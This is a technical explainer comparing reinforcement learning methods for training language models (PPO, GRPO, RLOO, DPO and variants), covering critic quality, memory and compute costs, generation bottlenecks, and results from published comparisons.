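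The critic can usually learn faster than the policy because it has a simple prediction task. Yang and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to 0.000015 and the policy's to 0.000001. A bad critic can spoil training, but fixing it doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's rewards stayed flat.

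Explained variance also doesn't show whether the critic has learned to recognise hard prompts or to track the quality of an answer as it unfolds. Li and colleagues separated the two on mathematics problems. After 256 tokens, their critic ranked an attempt that would succeed above one that would fail 96% of the time when the attempts came from the whole pool of problems. When both were attempts at the same problem, it did little better than chance at first and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens. Until much of the reasoning was visible, then, the critic was mostly a baseline for the prompt, which RLOO gets from a few extra samples.

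The critic was also biased against longer attempts, giving them lower values than shorter attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. *TPPO* (2026) tries to make critics follow an answer more closely by building each prediction as a running sum of one contribution per token. Compared with a standard critic, this raised the share of cases in which the prediction moved in the right direction by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

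### GRPO: PPO without the critic

If the critic is hard to train and works partly as a baseline for the prompt, an obvious step is to remove it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its *DeepSeekMath* paper in 2024, does this. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but samples a group of answers to each prompt, and every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

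$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The four answers from the last section have rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The table compares these answers with a group whose rewards are a tenth as large.

| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 4 | 1.33, −1.33, −2.67, 2.67 | 0.63, −0.63, −1.26, 1.26 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.4 | 0.13, −0.13, −0.27, 0.27 | 0.63, −0.63, −1.26, 1.26 |

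Within one group of answers, RLOO and GRPO agree up to a constant factor, but they weight groups differently. RLOO makes a small update when the answers' rewards are nearly equal, while GRPO can give that group the same weight as one with a larger gap. Equal weighting is questionable with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because a reward gap of 0.1 means that people would choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, while a gap of 1 means 73%.

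Dividing by the standard deviation makes more sense when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. If half are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. The division adds weight to problems that the policy rarely solves, and Lambert notes that these may be some of the most valuable to learn from. It also adds weight to problems that the policy almost always solves, where there is less left to learn.

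GRPO usually differs from RLOO in two other ways. It puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and it averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. This averaging gives each token in a bad 500-token answer a tenth of the weight of a token in a bad 50-token answer, so training discourages long failures less strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed length instead and does not divide by the standard deviation.

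Without division by the standard deviation, the first group's advantages are 1, −1, −2 and 2, which are three quarters of RLOO's. If the program also makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and moves the KL penalty from the loss into the reward, Dr. GRPO is equivalent to RLOO with a different learning rate.

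## What online sampling and the critic cost, and what sampling gains

Much of the appeal of RLOO and GRPO is that they don't need PPO's critic, which is often as large as the policy and takes memory and time to train. Sampling fresh answers is also slow, so some methods train on stored comparisons instead.

### Memory

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter to hold its weights. A model in training typically needs 16: 2 for the weights, 2 for their gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. Li and colleagues use these totals in *Unlocking the Critic*. The table applies them to a setup where every model has 8 billion parameters.

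| Model | State | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 128 GB | None |
| Reward model | Frozen | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB | 160 GB |

Removing the critic saves 44% of the memory. PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs to hold these models, while RLOO exactly fills two.

The saving is much smaller when the critic is smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy had a critic and a reward model of 6 billion parameters each. By the same count, the policy takes 2,800 GB, the reference model 350 GB, the critic 96 GB and the reward model 12 GB, so removing the critic saves only 3% of the memory. A critic that shares the policy's network and adds one extra output needs almost no extra memory for weights.

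The totals leave out two large items, activations and the generation cache. Activations are the network's intermediate results, and backpropagation needs them for every token in the update. Many programs save memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest, which adds about a third to the computation in each update. The generation cache holds results for earlier tokens so that the network doesn't process the whole answer again for each new token. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at 2 bytes per number, an answer of 4,000 tokens needs about 0.5 GB of cache, and 100 such answers need 52 GB.

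Training on problems with checkable answers can require fewer models. A program that checks the answers replaces the reward model, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models turn off the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary.

### Operations per token

A network with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to process one token. Training on that token takes about $6P$ in total, because backpropagation requires roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Li and colleagues use these figures to compare training with and without updates to the critic. The table extends their count to the classic pipeline, with four models of equal size and one update per batch.

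| Work on each token of an answer | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Log-probability under the policy | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Log-probability under the reference model | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Reward model | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Critic's prediction | $2P$ | None |
| Policy update | $6P$ | $6P$ |
| Critic update | $6P$ | None |
| Total | $22P$ | $14P$ |

Removing the critic cuts the number of operations by 36%. If the program instead makes four passes over each batch, as Huang and colleagues did, removing the critic cuts the total by 45%, from $58P$ to $32P$. With a single update per batch, the separate pass for the policy's log-probabilities is redundant because the update also computes them.

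### The critic's share of training time

Operation counts don't reflect how efficiently the hardware carries out each step, so measured times are more informative. Li and colleagues published detailed timings in September 2026 from training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with eight A100 GPUs. Each training step used 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens, eight for each of 128 problems. The PPO run had no KL penalty, and a program checked the final answers, so it needed no reward model.

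They compared ordinary PPO with a version that used a frozen, already trained critic. The frozen critic supplied the baseline and replaced the checking program. The reward was 1 if the critic's prediction at the end of an answer was high enough after a correction for length, and 0 otherwise.

| Part of a training step | PPO | PPO with a frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 181 s | 176 s |
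| Log-probabilities under the policy | 43 s | 42 s |
| Critic's predictions | 38 s | 37 s |
| Policy update | 160 s | 156 s |
| Critic update | 151 s | None |
| Other | 6 s | 6 s |
| Whole step | 582 s | 421 s |

These are medians, so the parts don't add up exactly. Freezing the critic shortened the step by 28%, almost entirely by removing the critic update. Peak reserved memory fell from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU. The 16-byte and 2-byte figures predict a saving of 7.0 GB, and Li and colleagues attribute the other 2.4 GB to activations that the critic's backpropagation no longer had to store. Over 300 steps, GPU-hours fell from 388 to 281.

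A method with no critic would also save the 37 seconds of predictions, bringing the step down to about 384 seconds if nothing else changed. It would also remove the need to train a good critic first. Li and colleagues did this with 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours plus 38 for validation and used about 563,000 checked answers. At a saving of 107 GPU-hours per run, it would take nearly nine runs to make up those 939 GPU-hours. Counting all of them against the critic is harsh, though, because the same 800 steps also produced the policy from which every later run started.

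The frozen critic trained the policy about as well as the checking program did. After 300 steps, average accuracy on four tests was 41.1% with the frozen critic and 41.8% with ordinary PPO. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so both methods improved it by less than two percentage points.

### Why generation is slow

Generating an answer and computing its log-probabilities take about the same number of operations, but in the PPO run generation took four times as long. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the network has to run once per token. When the answer is finished, the network can compute the log-probabilities of all its tokens in one pass.

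To generate each token of an answer, the GPU must read all the model's weights from its memory. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, so a GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second needs at least 8 milliseconds per token, or 41 seconds for an answer of 5,120 tokens. Faster arithmetic wouldn't reduce this time. Generating many answers in parallel produces more tokens in the same time, because the GPU can use each read of the weights to generate one token for every answer.

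Answers in a batch also finish at different times. Suppose a GPU generates four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens in parallel. It needs 1,000 runs of the network, enough to produce 4,000 tokens, but the answers contain only 1,600. The software can start a new answer whenever one finishes, but towards the end of the batch none are left, and the GPUs work at a fraction of their capacity until the last answer finishes.

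Cutting answers off earlier reduces generation time. When Li and colleagues lowered the answer limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, PPO's generation time fell from 181 to 135 seconds, and the compute used for 300 steps fell from 388 to 327 GPU-hours. Average accuracy on their two validation tests also fell, from 48.3% to 46.6%.

Generation took 31% of the step with ordinary PPO and 42% with the frozen critic. The share is smaller when the program makes several updates from each batch, but Li and colleagues expect generation to dominate as reasoning and multi-step tasks get longer. Once the critic is removed, generation is the natural next thing to make more efficient.

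### More answers instead of a critic

RLOO replaces the critic's predictions with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Whether this saves computation depends on whether RLOO and PPO are compared on the same number of answers or the same number of prompts. If both train on 1,024 answers, RLOO needs 36% fewer operations, but with four answers per prompt it covers only 256 prompts, while PPO can cover 1,024 with one answer each. To cover 1,024 prompts, RLOO needs 4,096 answers. It then uses $4 \times 14P = 56P$ operations per prompt for each token of answer length, about two and a half times PPO's $22P$.

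The first comparison is usually fairer because RLOO's extra answers are also training data, and the prompts need no human labels, so there is little need to cover them all at once. The memory saving is the same in both comparisons. Many developers also sample several answers per prompt with PPO, as Li and colleagues did, and they can switch to RLOO without sampling more.

Methods without a critic still have to update the policy on every token of every answer. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) try to shorten these updates. They estimated the chance of success at points partway through solutions to math problems by generating 32 continuations from each point. The chance often settled well before the end of the solution, so they expect later tokens to contribute less to learning.

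Their program picks a random cutoff for each answer and updates the policy only on the tokens before it. To keep the gradient correct on average, it divides each token's contribution by the probability of keeping that token. Suppose it always keeps the first half of a 1,000-token answer and keeps the second half 50% of the time. Tokens in the second half then count double when kept, and the average update covers 750 tokens. By the count above, the total falls 11%, from $14P$ to $12.5P$ per token.

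Hwang and Kim report large savings in computation and peak memory, with accuracy close to that of other critic-free methods. But the random cutoffs add noise to the gradient, and they don't shorten generation because the reward depends on the complete answer.

### Generating and training at the same time

In the simplest arrangement, the same GPUs alternate between generating answers and training on them. In asynchronous training, one group of GPUs generates answers with a recent copy of the policy while another group trains on earlier answers. The training group regularly sends its new weights to the generating group.

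Splitting the GPUs between generation and the other jobs saves time because the GPUs are idle less, not because there is less work. In the PPO run above, generation occupied eight GPUs for 181 seconds of each 582-second step. The same work would keep about two and a half GPUs busy for the whole step, leaving five and a half for everything else. If every job sped up in exact proportion to the number of GPUs, the split would save nothing. With the split, the generating GPUs can start on new prompts while the longest answers finish, and each group can use software and memory settings suited to its job.

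The disadvantage is that the policy trains on stale answers. If it makes four updates per batch and trains on answers from two batches earlier, it has changed eight times since it generated them. The section on REINFORCE gave a case where old answers push the policy the wrong way unless the program reweights them. PPO's probability ratio reweights each token, but clipping discards more of the data as the delay grows. A token with a positive advantage that becomes 5% more likely with each update passes the usual clipping limit of 1.2 after four updates, so it contributes nothing to the policy update if its answer is already four updates old when training on it begins.

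A short delay is therefore much safer than a long one. The acceptable delay depends on how fast the policy changes, so the learning rate and the number of updates per batch matter as much as the delay.

### Training without sampling

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, avoids generation altogether by training on a fixed set of comparisons. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy from the section on the KL penalty, by which an answer's reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z$. That last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $h(y) = \log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ for the log-ratio under the policy in training. The DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is then

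$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected answer's to −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward gap is 0.3, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 57%, and the loss is 0.554.

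DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which together take 144 GB at 8 billion parameters. Because the stored answers never change, the program can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and then remove that model from memory, which reduces the total to 128 GB.

The difference in operations between DPO and PPO depends on how much PPO samples. The counts here assume all answers have the same length. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made three passes over the data with DPO, which takes $2 \times (3 \times 6P + 2P) = 40P$ per comparison for each token of answer length. PPO with one answer per prompt and one update takes $22P$, plus $12P$ to fit the reward model to the same comparison, for a total of $34P$. So a short PPO run can need no more operations than DPO, although generation makes it slower. Huang and colleagues sampled each post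 eight or nine times and made four passes over every batch, which takes about $500P$ per post.

### Three comparisons from 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report the largest advantages for PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on two sets of conversations and Code Llama models on programming problems. They also tried iterated DPO, which generates new answers with the latest policy, labels them with a reward model or test cases, and runs DPO again.

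| Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety conversations, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety conversations, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved, 34-billion-parameter model | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
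| Competition programming problems solved, 34-billion-parameter model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On general conversation, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO, lost 30%, and tied the rest. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

The programming results are the most dramatic, but they are weak evidence about learning from human feedback. The reward was 10 if a program passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model for PPO to exploit. DPO's score of 0.0% also suggests that its training broke down, and Xu and colleagues report that the resulting policy wrote meaningless code fragments.

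PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. With a small batch and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Normalisation raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, even the tuned version scored 29.4%, slightly below SFT's 30.0%. Tuning mattered much less on general conversation, where the untuned version scored 0.706, already above both forms of DPO.

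Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a broader set of tests. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, based on Llama 2, with both methods on the same comparisons. These came from five datasets, with up to 60,908 comparisons from each. They averaged the results of 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
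| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO was statistically significant, but the choice of data mattered more. DPO with UltraFeedback beat PPO with any of the other four datasets.

The gap between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored higher on coding with every dataset, by an average of 2.9 points, but averaged 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. With each of the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

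PPO can also train on prompts that have no comparisons, which DPO can't. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. The benefit didn't extend to the overall average, which fell slightly, from 62.8 to 62.4, when mathematics and coding prompts were added to the general mixture. With a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO again scored higher than DPO, 64.9 to 64.1, and a larger reward model raised PPO's score to 65.8. Adding the extra prompts then lowered it to 58.9.

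Both studies changed the training algorithm as well as the source of the answers, so neither isolates the effect of sampling. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same algorithm throughout: IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on stored comparisons, while the online version trained on pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model fitted to those same comparisons.

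A separate "golden" preference model judged the results in place of people. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model instead of equal computation. On all four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), the online version generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak performance. Its lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the team tried many settings for it and barely tuned the online version.

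This is the cleanest evidence that sampling itself helps, but the simulated judge may not agree with people, and the team didn't use the strongest models of the time. Comparing at equal divergence also leaves out the extra compute that sampling requires. All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so the direction of their results is more useful than the size of the gaps.

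### Why fresh answers can help

It isn't obvious that sampling should help, because both methods start from the same human comparisons, and the reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from those comparisons and its pretraining.

One explanation concerns how much of the space of possible answers the data cover. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, summarise a theorem by Song and colleagues. Let $\mu$ be the process that produced the stored answers. The data have global coverage if some constant $C$ satisfies

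$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

for every possible policy $\pi$. By the theorem, methods like DPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy. Online methods need the condition to hold only for the best policy itself.

No real dataset can satisfy global coverage with a useful value of $C$. If $\mu$ produces an answer once in a million times, a policy that always gives that answer has a ratio of a million. There are about $10^{255}$ possible answers of 50 tokens, so the ratio must be at least $10^{255}$ for some of them. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for DPO, though DPO often works well anyway.

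Xu and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can go wrong. A prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only stored comparison ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the second answer's probability is 0, however the policy divides the remaining probability between the other two. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody judged the third answer. Under PPO's objective, the KL penalty for that policy is infinite.

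The example overstates PPO's protection, because a real language model gives every answer a nonzero probability. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of 0.001, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 6. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty would be only 0.3 points, so a reward model that overrated the third answer by one point could lead PPO to a similar policy. PPO still protects more than DPO does, because it measures the penalty on the answers the policy gives, while DPO computes its loss only on stored ones.

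Raheja and Pochhi attribute the online advantage to exploration, since a policy that samples can find good answers missing from the data. This works only if the reward model scores those new answers well. The KL penalty on fresh answers offers a second explanation. HyPO, a method they describe, makes use of it by combining DPO's loss on stored comparisons with a KL penalty on newly sampled answers:

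$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. HyPO has to generate answers, but it needs no reward model to score them.

Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored answers convincingly explained the gap. Larger policies and a different kind of loss didn't remove it either. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers.

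Suppose the policy gives each of two stored answers a probability of $10^{-20}$. DPO can lower its loss by making one a hundred times as likely as the other, but the policy will still practically never write either. The change affects the policy's behaviour only through its effect on the probabilities of other answers. Online training works directly on answers the policy does write, including its typical mistakes.

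Two other results support this account. Tang and colleagues found that stored data worked better when the answers came from a model close to the starting policy. On the safety conversations, Xu and colleagues got 55.4% safe answers from DPO when they started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. The figure rose to 71.8% when they first gave that model extra supervised training on safe answers from the same dataset.

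### DPO with fresh answers

If the main benefit comes from sampling, DPO should gain from it too. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, two rounds of iterated DPO raised the share of safe answers to 99.7%, matching PPO, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. On general conversation, iterated DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO in reward model score.

Online DPO loses much of the original DPO's saving in memory and computation. It needs the policy, the reference model and the reward model, which take 160 GB at 8 billion parameters, the same as RLOO. It also has to generate answers throughout training.

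The two methods are close relatives. With two answers per prompt, RLOO gives them advantages of $R_1 - R_2$ and $R_2 - R_1$, and its average gradient for the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 - R_2)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\right]$$

If the reward model prefers the first answer, the direction that lowers the DPO loss is

$$\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\right]$$

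where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the policy's own probabilities imply. The brackets are identical, so for a single pair the methods differ only in the weight they give it. RLOO gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in penalised reward. DPO ignores the size of the reward model's preference, and its weight shrinks as the policy's probabilities come to agree with the label.

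## Tests of PPO against REINFORCE

A critic as large as the policy accounts for 44% of the memory PPO needs for its models and slows down every training step, so PPO is worth using over REINFORCE only if it produces better policies. In a direct test published in 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO produced worse policies than REINFORCE.

### The 2024 comparison

The team compared the methods in three settings. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to answer users in dialogue. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogue task. The dialogue data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) comparisons. Within each setting, all methods that used a reward model shared the same one. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 test answers from each policy with reference answers. These were human-written summaries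 for the Reddit task and answers that labellers had preferred for the dialogue task.

Besides PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, the team tested three other methods. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without the probability ratio or clipping, so it still has a critic. RAFT samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the best one. DPO trains on the stored comparisons.

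| Method | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) | Mean answer length in tokens, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT, four answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RAFT, two answers | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
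| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10 points on summaries and by 32 on dialogue with Llama. REINFORCE with a running average, the simplest method in the table, also beat PPO in all three settings. Its 3-point lead on summaries could be chance, because a win rate of about 70% over 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but its 23-point lead on dialogue with Llama is far too large to be chance.

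RLOO also made better use of its samples than RAFT, which throws away every answer except the best. With two answers per prompt, RLOO did about as well as RAFT with four, or better. Adding random noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT's results much more than RLOO's. Noise can give the wrong answer the highest reward, and RAFT then trains on that answer alone, while RLOO still learns from the others.

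### Which parts of PPO made the difference

Most of PPO's deficit against REINFORCE came from the changes that separate it from vanilla policy gradient, a method intermediate between the two. Vanilla policy gradient adds a critic to REINFORCE and gives each token its own advantage. These changes lowered the win rate by 0.3 points on summaries, 1.5 on dialogue with Pythia and 3.0 on dialogue with Llama. PPO also changes $\lambda$ and adds the probability ratio and clipping. This lowered the win rate by a further 2.8 points on summaries, 7.2 on dialogue with Pythia and 20.3 on dialogue with Llama.

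Further runs with Llama on dialogue varied $\lambda$, which sets how far the advantages depend on the critic's predictions instead of the reward the answer received. The reward fell with each reduction in $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0. At $\lambda = 1$ an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias, so this pattern suggests that the critic's predictions were biasing the policy's updates at lower values.

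Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went about as well without it and the similar limit on the critic. Removing the probability ratio as well gave a slight improvement, if anything.

This result is limited evidence against clipping, because clipping could have had little effect in this setup. The team made only two updates from each batch, and every ratio is 1 at the first update, so clipping could only affect the second. The learning rate was also low (0.000001), so the policy changed little between the two updates. The result supports leaving out clipping under those conditions, but it doesn't show what would happen with 16 updates per batch.

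### Why a simple method might be enough

Ahmadian and colleagues explain their results by three differences between RLHF and the problems for which researchers developed PPO.

Training from random behaviour produces very noisy gradients, and one bad update can ruin the policy, but RLHF starts from a capable model. The team found that after the first token of an answer, the Llama SFT model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that with so few likely choices, the gradient is already stable enough, and reducing its noise further isn't worth the bias that a critic introduces.

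The second difference is that the reward model scores only the complete answer, so a critic has no real intermediate rewards to predict. The third is that transitions are deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

These points explain why REINFORCE can work in RLHF, but they don't rule out a benefit from a critic. Even if the policy picks its top token 60% of the time, the chance that it does so 50 times in a row is about 1 in 120 billion, so answers to the same prompt, and their rewards, can still differ greatly. Although transitions are deterministic, the policy still samples its tokens, so after any given token it may finish the answer well or badly. The critic estimates the average reward over those possible endings. A reward that arrives only at the end also makes it harder to tell which tokens contributed to it, which is another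 reason to use a critic.

Results from outside language modelling also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise over many steps, are also fine-tuned from a capable pretrained model and rewarded for the finished image. Yet *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that REINFORCE needed more samples than PPO and gave worse results. The best method, LOOP, combined PPO's update with several samples per prompt, as in RLOO.

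Training without a critic doesn't seem to require a strong starting point either. In *Group Policy Gradient*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on four standard control tasks. They kept PPO's clipping but replaced the critic with the average result of a group of parallel runs at the same time step.

| Task | Parallel runs | Group average | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 |
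| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 74 | 118 |
| Lunar lander | 128 | 257 | 201 |

The scores are rewards after 200 rounds of training. PPO did better with 4 parallel runs, and the group average did better with 128. The critic seems to have helped most when there were few samples to average, though on the lunar lander PPO's lead was larger with 16 runs than with 4. The number of samples could still be another reason for REINFORCE's success in RLHF, where a batch often contains hundreds of answers.

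### Was it a fair test of PPO?

On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence, while RLOO's averaged about 60. Ahmadian and colleagues note the difference but don't explain it. PPO's short answers suggest a problem with its training run, since a policy that answers requests for help so briefly has probably not learned what the labellers wanted.

Length may also have influenced the judge. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and machine judges tend to favour longer answers. Among the seven methods that generated answers during training, those that wrote longer answers won more often, except that RAFT with four answers wrote slightly longer answers than RLOO with four but won slightly less often. Length can't explain all of the results, because DPO wrote by far the longest answers and didn't have the highest win rate. A policy that learns more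 from the reward model may also write longer answers for good reasons. But the 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO is partly a comparison of full answers with very short ones.

PPO's poor result against DPO is another warning sign. PPO lost to DPO by 30 points on dialogue with Llama, whereas Xu et al. and Ivison et al. both found PPO better overall in the 2024 studies described in the last section. Xu et al. also found that a badly tuned PPO run could leave the policy worse than the SFT model it started from.

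Other teams got better results from PPO on the summaries too. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces another method without a critic, trained smaller Pythia models on the same Reddit data and also used GPT-4 as the judge. Its PPO policy with 2.8 billion parameters won 67.4% of comparisons with human-written summaries, about the same as the 67.6% that Ahmadian and colleagues measured for a model more than twice as large. PPO beat DPO by 14 points, but by only one in the earlier comparison.

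*REBEL* lists a win rate of 77.6% for the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy that Huang and colleagues trained. RLOO's best result in the 2024 comparison was 77.9%, so a better PPO run might have closed the gap on summaries. The comparison isn't controlled, because each team trained its own SFT and reward models. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as the judge for their main results, and a different judge could easily shift a win rate by several points.

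A badly trained critic could explain both PPO's low win rates and the effect of $\lambda$. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and chose the lowest, 0.000001, for every method. They list no separate rate for the critic, whereas the PPO runs on reasoning and terminal tasks described earlier used a critic learning rate 10 or 15 times the policy's. A critic that learns too slowly makes poor predictions, and a lower $\lambda$ makes those predictions affect the policy more. Huang and colleagues got good summaries with both $\lambda = 0.95$ and clipping, so neither is harmful in itself. They started the critic from the reward model and used three times Ahmadian and colleagues' learning rate. This doesn't prove that the critic was at fault, but a poor critic is a more likely explanation than a general failure of PPO.

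RLOO may also have had more data than PPO. The stated batch size is 512, and the team notes that RLOO with two answers per prompt used half as many samples as RAFT with four over the same number of steps. This implies that the batch size counts prompts, so RLOO with four answers would have trained on 2,048 answers per batch, compared with 512 for a method that samples one. The team doesn't state how many answers PPO sampled per prompt. But extra samples can't explain why REINFORCE with a running average beat PPO, since that method needs only one answer per prompt.

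Other limits apply to all the methods. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation, which matters because their main argument for RLOO is that it raises the reward faster. They also picked each policy's best checkpoint by its reward, which can't reveal over-optimisation because the reward keeps rising after quality falls. GPT-4's win rates broadly followed the rewards, so there is no sign of severe over-optimisation, but they didn't compare PPO and RLOO at equal KL divergence or have people judge the answers.

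### Other tests with a learned reward model

Later comparisons have mostly found that methods without a critic do at least as well as PPO. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced an open implementation of RLOO, reports that RLOO trained two to three times as fast as PPO and had competitive win rates, again with GPT-4 as the judge. These win rates fit the high PPO scores listed in *REBEL* better than the large gaps in the 2024 comparison.

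The papers that introduced ReMax and REINFORCE++ also report results comparable to PPO's or better. In both cases, the researchers who proposed each method also ran the comparison, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune PPO. REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipped update, so comparing it with PPO tests the effect of removing the critic but not the clipping.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports the largest gap between PPO and REINFORCE after the 2024 comparison. It trained a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Both methods used the same Bradley-Terry reward model, whose loss gave more weight to stronger preferences. REINFORCE used the leave-one-out baseline with four answers per prompt, which makes it RLOO. PPO's critic was initialized from the reward model. PPO ran for two rounds, and the second used the best policy from the first as both its starting point and its reference model.

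| Measure | Before RL | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 58.6 | 85.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 38.1 | 43.8 | 57.6 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.22 | 8.74 | 8.98 |
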